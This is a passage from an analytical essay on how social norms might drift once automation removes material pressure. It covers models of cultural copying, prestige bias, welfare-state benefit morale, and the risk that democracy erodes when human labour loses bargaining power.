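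Millidge's case against slack has three weak points. One is that competition might not be needed to maintain kindness, even if it created it. Affection and anger are partly innate, as Millidge says when he finds them in pets and other mammals, and a few generations of comfort would not remove them. The learned values built on those drives would be easier to lose.

Millidge also moves quickly from losing fitness to losing what people value. Most departures from what survival demands lower the chance of survival, almost by definition, but that doesn't mean most are bad in any other sense. A town that gave up cattle raiding for choral singing would get worse at raiding, but its people might not lose anything they value. Under abundance, the loss of fitness might hardly matter either.

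Finally, competition has also produced much that few people would want to keep. It often rewards people for cooperating against others, and that cooperation has rarely extended to those too weak to retaliate. So Millidge gives good reason to doubt that slack alone would improve values, but much less reason to think it would make them worse.

### Which norms would lose their support

How exposed a norm is to drift depends on what else supports it. The table lists the main pressure that abundance would remove from each of seven norms and the support that would remain. No study has measured these supports side by side, so the entries are reasoned guesses.

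| Norm | Pressure that goes | Support that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Work ethic | Idle people and their families go short | Pride in skill, the respect of others, enjoyment of some work |
| Thrift | A bad harvest or a lost job ruins those without savings | Dislike of waste, and things that stay scarce, such as land |
| Honesty in trade | Cheats lose customers and then their living | Anger at cheats, courts, the habit of honesty among friends |
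| Military courage | Peoples who cannot fight lose their land or freedom | Admiration for bravery, and uses in sport and rescue |
| Political inclusion | Rulers need willing workers and soldiers | Constitutions, rival parties, belief in equality |
| Courtesy | Rude people lose help that they depend on | Daily contact and instant disapproval |
| Parental care | Neglected children die or cannot support themselves | Love, children's own demands, the law |

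The work ethic looks the most likely to fade, because it takes effort every day and its main reward would be gone. Military courage would lose its purpose just as completely if machines did the fighting, but it might last longer because it takes almost no effort in peacetime. For generations, people could go on admiring a readiness to die in battle without anyone having to act on it, much as the Tahoe squirrels kept their response to snakes. Their admiration would then be a poor guide to how they would behave in a war.

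Thrift and honesty in trade fall in between. Saving matters less when nobody can be ruined, though it also takes less self-denial when there is plenty. A trader who doesn't depend on customers has less to fear from a bad reputation, but also less to gain from cheating. Honesty is more likely to last than thrift because people also need it outside trade, and someone who habitually lies to customers will find it hard not to lie to friends.

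Courtesy is cheap, and someone who is rude finds out immediately that others dislike it. Its forms might change quickly, but some version would probably survive. Parental care costs a great deal, yet it rests on an attachment that is much older than any norm. What parents teach is less secure. The parents in Lindbeck and Nyberg's model, for example, would have little reason to instil a work ethic if nobody had to earn a living. Children might grow up as loved as ever and with quite different values. (Values also shift with rising wealth in ways that surveys can track, which is a separate influence from the loss of selection.)

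### Would rulers still need the people?

Political inclusion is unusual in the table because the pressure behind it acts on rulers. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues that democracy may be a fad. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time most were dictatorships. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, and trends of that length have reversed before, as when the democracies of ancient Greece died out after a few centuries.

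To explain the recent rise, he draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and argues that industrialisation gave elites less reason to resist democracy. Landowning elites had reason to fear giving poor people the vote, since voters could divide up the land. Factories are harder to divide and easier to move abroad, and their owners benefit from public schools that train their workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous for elites once crowds could gather in cities and states depended on mass armies.

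Automation could undo both changes. If human labour had little value, a strike would threaten nobody, and machines could replace soldiers who refused to fire on a crowd. Owners would gain nothing from an educated public. They would also have more to lose from elections, because most voters would live on welfare payments and could demand a larger share without disrupting production. Garfinkel estimated about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, far fewer people will live in democracies, but warned against taking the number too seriously.

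The historical part of this argument is weaker than the economic part. Garfinkel gives examples of trends that reversed but doesn't count how many lasted. Some trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer than two centuries. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that democracies are sturdier than they look. High economic development has continued to sustain them, party competition has been hard to stop even in poorer countries, and democracies that backslid have more often survived than broken down.

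That record is encouraging, but it can't show what automation would do, because nearly all rich democracies have also had a workforce that employers and governments needed. Abundance should help if wealth itself protects democracy, but if the protection came from people's bargaining power, abundance could remove it even while incomes were rising. States funded by oil would be a better test, since their governments can be rich without needing many workers.

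Losing political inclusion would matter more than losing any other norm in the table, because people with no say in government might also lose their share of what the machines produce.

### Evidence from welfare states

Generous welfare states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a norm loses its economic support. The economist Assar Lindbeck argued in the 1990s that such states might slowly weaken the norms they depend on. At first, shame would keep people from taking full advantage of new benefits, but it would fade as more people lived on them. In a model he built with Sten Nyberg and Jörgen Weibull, a severe recession can push so many people onto benefits that a society flips from low taxes and a strong norm to high taxes and a weak one.

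Researchers have tested this with a survey question about whether claiming government benefits to which one is not entitled can ever be justified. They call reluctance to do so "benefit morale." Heinemann (2008), in *Is the Welfare State Self-Destructive?*, used four waves of the World Values Survey and found lower benefit morale where benefits and unemployment had risen over the previous twenty years, and among people born later.

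Halla, Lackner and Schneider (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Dynamics of the Welfare State*, reran his analysis and found it fragile. When they compared each country only with itself over time, the links with benefits and unemployment disappeared. So did the difference between generations, once they allowed for the year of the survey. They then made their own estimates, published in a journal in 2010, from data on more than 30,500 people in 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2000. They scored morale from 1 to 10.

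Halla and colleagues found a delayed effect. When social spending was higher by one percentage point of GDP, morale was 0.03 points higher in the same year but 0.22 points lower ten years later. When unemployment was one percentage point higher, morale was 0.06 points higher in the same year but 0.09 points lower ten years later. Two extra percentage points of social spending would eventually lower morale by about 0.4 points, which is roughly how far the poorest households scored below the richest.

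These estimates deserve only moderate confidence. With 18 countries and three survey waves, the data had at most 54 combinations of country and wave, too few to estimate the effect year by year. Halla and colleagues chose lags of five and ten years because those gave the most robust results, so the ten-year delay is less certain than it sounds. Social spending also includes pensions and health care, which have little to do with whether working-age people cheat. The survey recorded what people said about cheating, not whether they cheated. After allowing for the other factors, morale had risen since 1990, so something else more than offset any harm welfare states were doing to the norm.

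There was no clear difference between generations, although Lindbeck had expected norms to change most as young people entered working life under the new rules. If the ten-year effect is real, it seems to have come largely from adults of all ages changing their minds, so a norm could weaken well before its older followers die.

Benefit fraud, however, differs from most of what abundance would bring because people profit from it. A generous welfare state makes honesty less necessary but also makes cheating more rewarding. If machines provided for everyone without conditions, there would be no benefits to claim falsely, and the norm against benefit fraud could disappear without anyone becoming less honest.

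## Random drift and directed change in models of copying

Under abundance, a person might live equally well whether she saves or spends, works or idles, but she and her children would still learn from other people. In mathematical models of copying, what then happens to norms depends mainly on whether people themselves favor some norms over others and on how many people they learn from.

A change in norms is unselected if the norms' effects on the people who hold them do not correct it. The economist Robin Hanson calls all such change "cultural drift", but it includes two different processes. In random drift, a trait becomes more or less common only through chance in whom people copy. In directed change, a consistent influence, such as a widespread preference for one option, pushes the trait in the same direction every time.

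*Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* (Morin, 2016) illustrates directed change with a faulty photocopier that makes every copy slightly darker than its original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page ends up black whatever was on it at first. If the copies came out lighter or darker at random, nobody could predict the final page. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) draws the same distinction between random copying errors and changes that favour some outcomes over others, and adds that the favoured outcomes need not be better adapted.

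### Chance alone

Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, explain random drift with a bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws two marbles, throws one away at random, duplicates the other and puts the matching pair back. After enough draws, all the marbles are the same colour, which happens much sooner with 10 marbles than with 1,000.

In the standard model, each member of a new generation copies one randomly chosen member of the last. If a share p of people hold a norm, the share in the next generation is p on average, with a variance of

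p(1 − p) / N,

where N is the effective number of people copied. This is the number of equally influential people who would produce the same amount of chance variation. Starting from an even split, it takes about 1.39N generations on average (2N ln 2) until everybody holds the norm or nobody does.

| | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in one generation, from an even split | 5 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
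| Average time until everyone agrees | 139 generations | 1,386 generations |
| The same, with 25-year generations | about 3,500 years | about 35,000 years |

When people copy each other at random, a norm that 90 percent of them hold has a 90 percent chance of eventually becoming universal. Population size affects how long this takes but not that probability. If 8 billion people all had equal influence, a norm that half of them held would typically gain or lose about 45,000 followers in a generation, or 0.0006 percentage points, which is negligible for an established norm.

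Random drift would matter only if a few people were the models for nearly everyone else. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) shows that the effective population size is (N − 1)/σ², where N is the actual population and σ² is the variance in how many learners copy each person. If all the learners in a town of 1,000 copy the same 20 people, with a new 20 picked at random each generation, the effective population size is about 20. Networks in which a few people have most of the connections lower it, while tight local clusters can raise it above the actual population.

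These few people needn't be anyone's only teachers. In a world of billions where half of all copying goes to 100 celebrities and the other half is spread evenly, two learners would share a role model about once in 400 times. The effective number would therefore be about 400, and an evenly split norm would typically move by 2.5 percentage points a generation. That is noticeable, but the population would still take more than 500 generations on average to reach agreement.

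Ordinary popularity has a much smaller effect. Egozi and Ram model learners who pick role models one after another, weighing each candidate's success against how many learners the candidate already has. They conclude that copying successful role models works like natural selection, while copying popular ones works like random drift. If all candidates are equally successful, their equations imply that the effective number is roughly the population multiplied by the weight on success. So even if popularity had 99 percent of the weight, a world of 8 billion would have an effective number of 80 million.

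Concentrated copying would also make people more alike. *Cultural Transmission on the Taskscape* applies to culture a formula by Motoo Kimura and James Crow, in which diversity settles at θ = 2Nμ. Here N is again the effective number, and μ is the chance that a learner introduces something new. Two people picked at random then share a variant with probability 1/(1 + θ). If one learner in 1,000 innovates, that probability is about 0.05 percent with an effective number of a million, but 83 percent with an effective number of 100.

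A generation in these formulas is one round of copying. That may take 25 years for values people learn in childhood, but adults who follow celebrities, or take advice from a handful of AI assistants, might copy again every year. Drift would then be 25 times as fast, though still negligible unless people copied from very few sources.

Luck affects new norms much more than established ones. If one person starts a custom that is no better or worse than the alternatives, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody in the next generation copies it, however large the population. So luck could decide which new norms catch on while hardly affecting what most people already believe.

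American baby names seem to behave this way. Hahn and Bentley compared the thousand most common names in each decade of the twentieth century with a simulation in which parents copied existing names at random and occasionally introduced a new one. Lansing and Cox report that the real mix of popular and rare names was consistent with the simulated one. Parents choose names with care, but their choices had no detectable common direction across the whole population.

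Lansing and Cox acknowledge that the test can miss weak selection. Names are also close to an ideal case for random drift because a child can live about as well with one name as with another, while few people are that indifferent between working and not working.

### A weak preference against a majority

Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, modelled what happens when people copy each other and also share a slight, stable liking for one option. In the version with conformity, each learner looks at three people. If all three agree, she copies them. If they split two to one, she joins the majority with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D runs from 0 for plain copying to 1 for always following the majority. Separately, a fraction α of the people without the preferred trait switch to it on their own. If p is the share who have the trait, the share in the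 next round is

p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p).

The middle term is negative while the preferred trait is in the minority, so conformity works against it. With full conformity (D = 1), the preferred trait always takes over if α exceeds 1/8. If the preference is weaker, a majority of more than three quarters can keep the other trait indefinitely. The table follows from setting the change to zero, which gives p = (1 ± √(1 − 8α))/4.

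| Preference α | Where the preferred trait gets stuck if it starts out rare | Starting share above which it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 36% |
| 0.12 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.13 | does not get stuck | any |

In a town where nearly everyone has a job but people lean slightly towards leisure, suppose 5 percent of workers per round felt like quitting regardless of what their neighbours did. About 6 percent of the town would be idle, and the work norm would survive. Abundance might strengthen the leaning towards leisure, because wages would no longer offset the appeal of free time. If the share of workers who felt like quitting each round (α) rose above 1/8, the norm would collapse.

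The collapse would be easy to miss at first. If α rises from 0.12 to 0.13, the idle share in the equation takes 21 rounds to grow from 20 to 30 percent, but only 16 more to reach 100 percent. Acerbi and de Courson suggest that such thresholds might explain some sudden cultural shifts, since a small change in preferences can trigger one.

A one-in-eight chance per round of breaking with the majority is a fairly strong preference, and the threshold is even higher if learners look at more than three people. With three, though, the threshold is D/8, so it falls as conformity falls. If D were 0.2, a preference of 1 in 40 would be enough. Since not everyone conforms, the full-conformity figure probably overstates how well an unpopular norm could survive.

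### When people copy the admired

In another version, each learner copies one person, and members of a small admired group are several times more likely than others to be copied. The preferred trait now wins eventually, however weak the preference is. Surprisingly, it wins sooner when people favour the admired group more strongly.

This happens because the admired people in the model have the same mix of traits as everyone else. Copying them more often doesn't push the population toward either trait, but it makes each trait's share fluctuate more. A trait that nobody prefers can disappear during these fluctuations, and it never returns because nobody adopts it on their own. The preferred trait can also fall close to zero, but a few people always rediscover it.

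When people favour the admired more strongly, everyone agrees sooner, but the average share with the preferred trait does not rise any faster. If α is 0.1 and the population starts evenly split, that average is about 82 percent after ten rounds, however strongly people favour the admired.

The certainty that the trait will spread to everyone also depends on nobody dropping it. Suppose that in each round 3 percent of people without the trait adopt it on their own and 1 percent of those with it drop it. Copying doesn't change the trait's average share, so in the long run that share would be 75 percent. If nearly everybody copied the same few people, the population might even swing from near-agreement on one option to near-agreement on the other.

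Celebrities are seldom a random sample of people, and if their values differ from other people's, copying them shifts values in a particular direction. Morin argues that prestige and conformity outweigh people's own preferences only where those preferences are weak. His example of a stronger preference is the direct gaze. Even babies look longer at faces that look back at them, and younger Renaissance painters made more portraits with a direct gaze than their elders had, despite the fame of the older masters.

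### Norms that vary by degree

Many norms are matters of degree, such as how many hours people expect each other to work, how much to give or how honest to be. In Acerbi and de Courson's model of such traits, each learner moves part of the way towards the average of three other people. This narrows the range of behaviour but leaves the overall average unchanged. If learners also share a preference, the average moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the preferred value in each round, and no majority can stop it. At 2 percent per round, the distance would halve in about 34 rounds.

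Morgan and Thompson (2020), in *Biased transformation erases traditions sustained by conformist transmission*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, conformists estimate what the majority does from limited observations, and a bias can distort the estimate. Even a weak bias reduced conformity's ability to preserve traditions, and in many cases removed it entirely.

Yan, Mathew and Boyd (2023), in *"Doing what others do" does not stabilize continuous norms*, modelled social penalties for deviating from a norm. When the norm and the penalties vary continuously, the penalties do not protect the norm, and weak preferences, moral beliefs or environmental pressures determine the outcome. Earlier models with only a few distinct options had found that penalties do protect a norm. Without any such preferences, beliefs or pressures, populations linked by migration converge on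 the same norm.

A simple example shows why the penalties fail. Suppose a town expects 40 hours of work a week. Each hour of extra leisure is worth 2 points to a person, and neighbours' disapproval takes away the square of the shortfall in hours. Everyone does best by working 39 hours, which gains 2 points and loses 1. Once 39 is normal, everyone does best at 38. Because small departures bring little disapproval, the norm slides without anyone defying it. A rule that people must have a job would not slide this way, because it allows no small departures.

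Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024), in *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, show how a shared leaning interacts with material payoffs. In their model, people tend to copy those who do well, but their estimates also lean towards a built-in bias. The norm settles at

(F × best-paying value + B × favoured value) / (F + B),

where F is the strength of the payoffs and B is the strength of the bias. Suppose that 50 hours of work a week pays best and people lean towards 20. If payoffs are four times as strong as the bias, the norm settles at 44 hours. If abundance reduced them to a quarter of its strength, the norm would settle at 26, and if payoffs stopped mattering it would settle at 20, even if the bias were very weak. The formula gives the destination but not how long it takes to get there.

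The same study describes an exception for habits that show which group someone belongs to. When people do better by being recognisable to their own group, groups stay different despite a shared bias, unless the bias is very strong. Groups that start out alike can even grow more different to keep the boundary clear. Manning and colleagues mention the Old Order Amish, who have kept their distinctive way of life while living close to other Americans. Abundance wouldn't end the wish to belong, so norms that mark a group could outlast norms that only help people make a living.

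All these results depend partly on what conformists aim for. Models of continuous traits often assume that they aim for the average, even though nobody may hold that position. If five people give nothing to charity and five give half their income, the average is a quarter, which nobody gives. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) instead models people as favouring clusters of similar opinions. The paper tests this model on an experiment in which people estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other answers and could then revise their own. Under many conditions, the cluster model predicted the revisions better than averaging did.

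In simulations, conformity to clusters often moved populations towards the ends of a scale faster than averaging did. Such conformity might also let a large cluster resist a weak preference, much as a majority can when there are only two options. If so, the claim that weak preferences always win for continuous norms would need qualifying. Estimating a correlation is also very different from deciding how to live.

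Together, the models suggest that a lack of selection would not necessarily cause values to change. If people had no shared leaning and learned from many others, established norms would stay roughly the same. If people shared a stable leaning, norms could move far in that direction even if no individual felt strongly about it.

Whether that would be value drift depends on what the leaning favours and whether people who held the earlier norms would have endorsed the result. A preference for ease might slowly erode a work ethic they cared about, while a dislike of cruelty might lead to reforms they would have welcomed on reflection. Yan and colleagues suggest that norms of contributing to the common good may need moral preferences, not only penalties for shirkers, to be stable. If they are right, such norms would be safer under abundance where people value fairness for its own sake.

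### Who still checks what works?

People can also find out for themselves whether a way of living works. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, analysed the same mix of checkers and copiers as the model in Nunn's chapter, but asked whether copying benefits a population. In his example, imaginary animals called snerdwumps have a baseline fitness of 1. The right choice adds b = 1 and the wrong one subtracts it. Checking lowers fitness by 0.9, while copying does not lower it. Each generation, the environment has an 80 percent chance of resetting at random. A snerdwump that checks has a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier among checkers has a fitness of 1.2, because it gets information only one generation old without the loss from checking.

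Copiers and checkers reach a balance when about 56 percent of the population are copiers. Both then have a fitness of 1.1, the same as everyone would have if copying didn't exist. Copying spreads because it benefits the copier, until outdated information cancels that advantage. At this point all the checkers choose correctly, but only 55 percent of the copiers do.

So someone has to keep checking whether the copied practice still works. If the rains start coming a month later, a village that follows its grandmothers' planting dates has nothing better to copy until someone notices the failed crops and tries another date.

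Rogers wrote about evolution in general, so applying the model to abundance is an inference. Suppose checking what works still takes an effort worth 0.9, but abundance reduces b, the difference the right choice makes. The share of copiers would settle at 78 percent when b is 0.95 and at 96 percent when b is 0.91. At 0.9, checking would no longer be worth the effort, so everyone would copy. A fall of a tenth in b would therefore end all checking, but only because checking was barely worth the effort to begin with.

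Norms would then lose their connection to the conditions they once suited. This would do people little harm while abundance lasted, since b measures what they lose by choosing badly. It could do great harm if the machines later failed and people had to rely on habits that nobody had tested for generations. Harm could also come sooner if the person who follows a norm isn't the one who suffers from it. For example, parents might see no reason to check whether their way of raising children works if their own comfort doesn't depend on it.

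The model leaves out much that could prevent this. Rogers notes that successful snerdwumps are no more likely than others to be copied, and that copiers never improve on what they learn. People often copy first and experiment if they are unhappy with the result. Rogers also warns that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where success depends on what others do. The model fits decisions about when to plant crops better than it fits honesty, because a liar learns from his neighbours' reactions without having to look for evidence.

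People might also keep checking whether their norms suit them after material stakes disappear. Someone who doesn't need thrift to stay fed can still ask whether it makes her happy. If enough people did so, and found that the same things suited them, norms would change according to their preferences rather than by chance. In Rogers's model, natural selection on genes adjusts the number of copiers over many generations. People can stop checking much faster, by deciding that it isn't worth the trouble.

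### What each model requires after abundance

The models predict unselected change under different conditions, and abundance would not automatically create all of them.

| Model | What would have to be true | What would happen to norms |
|---|---|---|
| Random drift | People have no shared leaning, and nearly everyone copies very few others | They wander in no particular direction |
| Acerbi and de Courson, conformity | There are two options, and the preference against the norm passes a threshold or already has enough followers | They may hold for a long time and then collapse |
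| Acerbi and de Courson, admired people | A stable preference exists, and almost nobody leans the other way | The preferred option eventually takes over |
| Manning and colleagues, material payoffs | The norm varies by degree, payoffs weaken and the norm doesn't mark a group | They slide towards whatever people already lean to |
| Rogers | Checking costs more than it is worth, and people don't copy those who do well | They lose touch with the conditions around them |

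The conditions for random drift seem the hardest to meet. Even where many people copy celebrities, most also learn from parents, teachers and friends, and they are rarely indifferent about how to live. It is much easier to find a preference that most people share but that material pressure used to hold back. For example, most people would rather avoid tedious work, so the number of hours they expect of each other could fall steadily once nobody needed the pay. The expectation that everyone has some occupation could last longer, because a person either meets it or doesn't, and a large majority can enforce it.

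## Prestige and the spread of norms that harm their holders

People copy those they admire, and this can spread a norm that leaves its followers poorer, sicker or with fewer children than their neighbours. Hardship can stop such a norm, and abundance would remove much of that hardship.

A maladaptive norm, one that lowers its holders' survival or reproduction, can gain ground if enough people outside their families learn it. Suppose that an ordinary adult shapes the values of four young people, two of them her own children and two from other families. People devoted to scholarship have one child instead of two, but pupils admire them, so each also shapes the values of four young people from other families. A scholar then has five learners to an ordinary adult's four, and the devotion spreads even as it halves its followers' families. (Low birth rates in rich countries might be a real case.)

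### Why copying admired people usually pays

In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson argue that people can't have the benefits of culture without some risk of picking up harmful beliefs. A young Aleut hunter cannot easily tell whether his father's and cousins' kayaks are better than other designs. He can try one or two changes, but a few outings won't show whether they help, so he does best to copy what he sees with small adjustments. Copying in this way will also lead him to accept some useless or dangerous customs. They compare this to our dislike of bitter tastes, which protects us from many poisons even though some poisons aren't bitter and some bitter foods are safe once cooked.

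The risk is greatest where people can't easily try a custom or see its results. Boyd and Richerson's examples include whom to marry and how to divide one's devotion between work and family, where few people live long enough to test several answers.

Learners can improve their odds by choosing whom to copy. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that people evolved to use prestige as a guide. Skilled people attract learners, who show them respect and do them favours. A newcomer who can't yet tell a good hunter from a lucky one can look for the person with the largest and most generous following. Egozi and Ram quote Henrich and Gil-White's definition of prestige as "freely conferred deference", as opposed to dominance, where people defer out of fear.

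The newcomer seldom knows which of the hunter's habits make hunts succeed, so it makes sense to copy many of them. If four habits help a lot and six do nothing or do slight harm, the copier still benefits overall. People may even copy across fields. Henrich and Broesch found that Fijian villagers preferred to learn from people they thought successful, even if they were successful at something else, so a great fisherman might attract learners who want to grow yams.

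### How a contest can run away

In a 1985 book, Boyd and Richerson described how this kind of copying could go badly wrong. They borrowed the idea from biologists' explanation of the peacock's tail, in which a showy trait and a preference for it pass to the same offspring and become more extreme together. Their example was Pohnpei, an island in Micronesia where men gained prestige by bringing enormous yams to feasts.

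Suppose that large yams at first come mostly from good farmers, so a young man who wants to farm well does well to learn from someone who grows them. He picks up the farmer's methods and his opinion of what makes a fine yam. The men with the largest yams tend to care most about size, so their learners end up with larger yams and a stronger taste for size. The next generation therefore passes over growers who would have impressed its grandparents and copies men whose yams are larger still. Eventually growers put so much labour into a few giant yams that size no longer shows who farms well, only who is willing to neglect the rest of the garden. People still admire large yams because they learned that taste from the growers they copied.

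Whether the contest runs away depends on how closely the taste follows the yams. Suppose the average yam at a feast weighs 10 kg, the average man most admires one of 12 kg, and each round of copying closes a quarter of the gap by making yams bigger. Let k be the number of kilograms by which the admired size rises for each kilogram added to the yams. In each round the gap is multiplied by

1 + (k − 1)/4.

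If k is 0.5, the gap closes and yams settle at 14 kg. If k is 1.2, the gap widens by 5 percent a round, and after 20 rounds the average yam weighs 26.5 kg while the average man admires one of 31.8 kg. For k to exceed 1, tastes must vary more from person to person than yam weights do, which is quite possible because admiring a giant yam takes much less work than growing one.

Hardship slows the contest. If men exhausted by their yams attract fewer learners, and this penalty per extra kilogram is half as strong as the pull of the gap, k has to exceed 1.5 for a runaway. The contest with a k of 1.2 then stops at about 16.7 kg. (The arithmetic assumes that yams and tastes stay equally varied throughout, which real ones might not.)

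The Pohnpei case illustrates the process but doesn't prove that it happened there. A huge yam may still take skill to grow, and it feeds the guests. Showing that a runaway occurred would require records of both the yams and people's taste for them over several generations.

A runaway would change values as well as behaviour. The last generation of growers would sincerely prize giant yams and might defend doing so after long reflection. If the first generation, on reflection, would have thought this a foolish way to live, the change would count as value drift.

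### Two models of prestige

Egozi and Ram's model shows how prestige can let harmful practices spread. In the model, learners weigh a potential role model's success against the number of people already copying that person. Suppose one person in a population of 1,000 has a new practice that, through its effect on success, makes people 0.5 percent more or less attractive as role models. Egozi and Ram's formula gives the chance that everyone eventually adopts it.

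| Weight on success | If the practice is slightly better | If the practice is slightly worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10% | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1% | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,060 |

With luck alone, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. So prestige in this model weakens selection against the worse practice but doesn't favour it. The selection becomes so weak that a slightly harmful practice spreads almost as often as a slightly helpful one. People can gain prestige without being more successful because whoever happens to attract the first few learners goes on to attract many more.

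Prestige is much more useful if the first learners judge for themselves. Egozi and Ram also simulated learners who could each choose the best balance between two cues, success and the crowd's choices. Early learners relied mainly on success, which made the crowd a better guide for later learners, who relied on it increasingly. In one example, the error in the trait they copied fell to 0.046, while learners who all used the same fixed balance had errors above 0.74.

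*Formalising prestige bias* leaves success out of its simulations, in which 100 people choose between two traits, neither better than the other. In one version, ten people permanently have ten times the prestige of the rest, as a doctor might because of her title. In the other, a person's prestige is the number of times others have already copied them.

When people rarely changed traits at random (once in 2,000 choices), one trait took over in both versions, though the other sometimes replaced it later. When random changes were more common (once in 100 choices), neither trait dominated in the version with fixed prestige, but in the version based on past copying, one trait usually dominated until the other abruptly replaced it. With a strong prestige bias, more than 80 percent of the population could switch in a single round, because so many people were copying the same few.

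The simulation exaggerates this concentration. Nearly everyone ended up copying one person, who then kept that position, and the paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The difference between the versions may also be due to how unequal prestige was rather than to its source.

Other models show what can happen once prestige no longer tracks success. In one by Yasuo Ihara, people gain status through behaviour that reduces how many children they have, and the behaviour spreads because others copy those with status. But as *Formalising prestige bias* points out, such models don't explain why prestige stopped tracking success. Abundance could be one reason, since it would make many kinds of competence irrelevant to how well people live, while people would still be in the habit of admiring others.

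### How people use prestige in experiments

Children notice prestige early. In an experiment that Egozi and Ram describe, three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child learned from the watched adult were more than twice as high. The effect was stronger when the adults showed how to use an object than when they showed which food they preferred.

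Adults can create prestige where none existed before. *Formalising prestige bias* cites an experiment by Brand and colleagues in which participants first copied successful players, then began to use how often others had copied a player as a reason to copy that player too.

People are also fairly careful about when they rely on prestige. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review two decades of laboratory work on cultural evolution and report that participants relied on prestige only when it predicted success and they had no direct information about who was succeeding. Participants also preferred to learn from someone whose prestige came from the same field as the task, which doesn't fit well with the Fijian villagers' willingness to learn across fields.

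These results count against the idea that people blindly follow the famous. They are weaker evidence about norms, because some choices in the experiments scored better than others, so there was a right answer that prestige could predict. Someone deciding how strictly to bring up a child, or whether ambition is worth the trouble, gets no such score. People turn to prestige when they lack direct evidence of success, and here they also have no easy way to discover that prestigious people choose no better than anyone else.

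### Remedies that spread because they fail

A harmful practice can spread even if nobody admires the people who follow it. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models medical treatments that sick people learn from other sick people. Observers can't judge how well a treatment works for someone else, so they copy whatever they see. People who use a bad remedy recover slowly, which makes them more likely to give it up, but they are also ill for longer, so more people see them using it.

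In the simplest case, people fall ill once and use the treatment only while ill. The average number of new users that each user creates is

c / (r + a + d),

where c is the number of people a sick user converts per year, r is the rate of recovery, a is the rate at which users give up, and d is the death rate. Tanaka and colleagues' standard values have a sick user convert 12 people a year and an untreated illness last two months. They imply the following.

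| Treatment | Average length of illness | New users per user |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the illness | 1 month | 0.99 |
| Does nothing | 2 months | 1.50 |
| Prolongs the illness by half | 3 months | 1.27 |

A treatment keeps spreading only if each user leads, on average, to more than one new user. The only treatment here that works falls short of that and dies out. The harmful treatment spreads, even though its users abandon it almost three times as fast as users of the worthless one.

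The result depends on the illness. Good treatments do better if people keep recommending them after they recover, if the illness keeps coming back, or if users quickly abandon what fails. The result also depends on observers being unable to tell what works. Tanaka and colleagues expect fewer useless ways of finding food than useless medicines, because anyone can see how much food a neighbour brings home. They doubt that prestige explains the popularity of alternative medicine in rich countries, where doctors have high status and have mostly opposed it.

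An obvious objection to this explanation is that a sick person can ask others whether a remedy helped. Tanaka and colleagues reply that the answers are unreliable, because many people would have recovered anyway and the placebo effect makes others feel better.

Something similar could happen with ways of living. People who find contentment may stop talking about how they found it, while those who are still unhappy keep trying regimes such as cold baths and self-examination and telling their friends about them. Abundance would give people more time for such regimes and fewer practical results to judge them by. Nobody has tested this extension of the model, and it would fail if contented people were just as eager to give advice.

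### Skills in small populations and the Tasmanian dispute

Populations can also lose useful knowledge even when no one wants to lose it. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia. He wrote that over about 8,000 years, Tasmanians lost valuable technologies that probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs.

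In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or talent, and a larger population has more chances of producing someone who does. If learners copy the most skilled person with probability p and their parents otherwise, average skill changes in each generation by

p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people who share what they know. If α is 8.6 times β and everyone copies the most skilled person, skill rises by 0.49β per generation in a population of 5,000 but falls by 0.42β in one of 2,000. Henrich estimated that the Tasmanian population was 5,000 before its decline and 2,000 after it.

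Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the history. If people learn only from their parents, or follow the majority, population size no longer affects skill. And the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up are bone points, which they made by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Afterwards they still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, both of which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also counted eight studies that had compared population size with at least one rival explanation for cultural complexity, and only two of them found that population size mattered.

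In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the model already allowed for learning from parents. In the equation, a small p slows the change but doesn't reverse it, and skill stays constant only if nobody copies the most skilled. They cited evidence that foragers do learn from great hunters, and objected that several of the negative studies had counted people within each group, although neighbouring groups shared what they knew. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

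Experiments haven't settled whether larger groups build up or keep more skill. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which they did. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, paper planes improved over the generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

Tasmania is therefore a poor example of the process, though the process itself remains plausible for difficult skills. Under abundance, a skill's survival would depend on how many people still practise it, which could be a tiny number even in a world of billions. Recordings and machines could preserve instructions for building a boat, but they might do less to preserve a skill such as calming a feud between two families, which people learn by watching others. A norm of settling disputes by talking would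 be hard to keep up if nobody was good at it.

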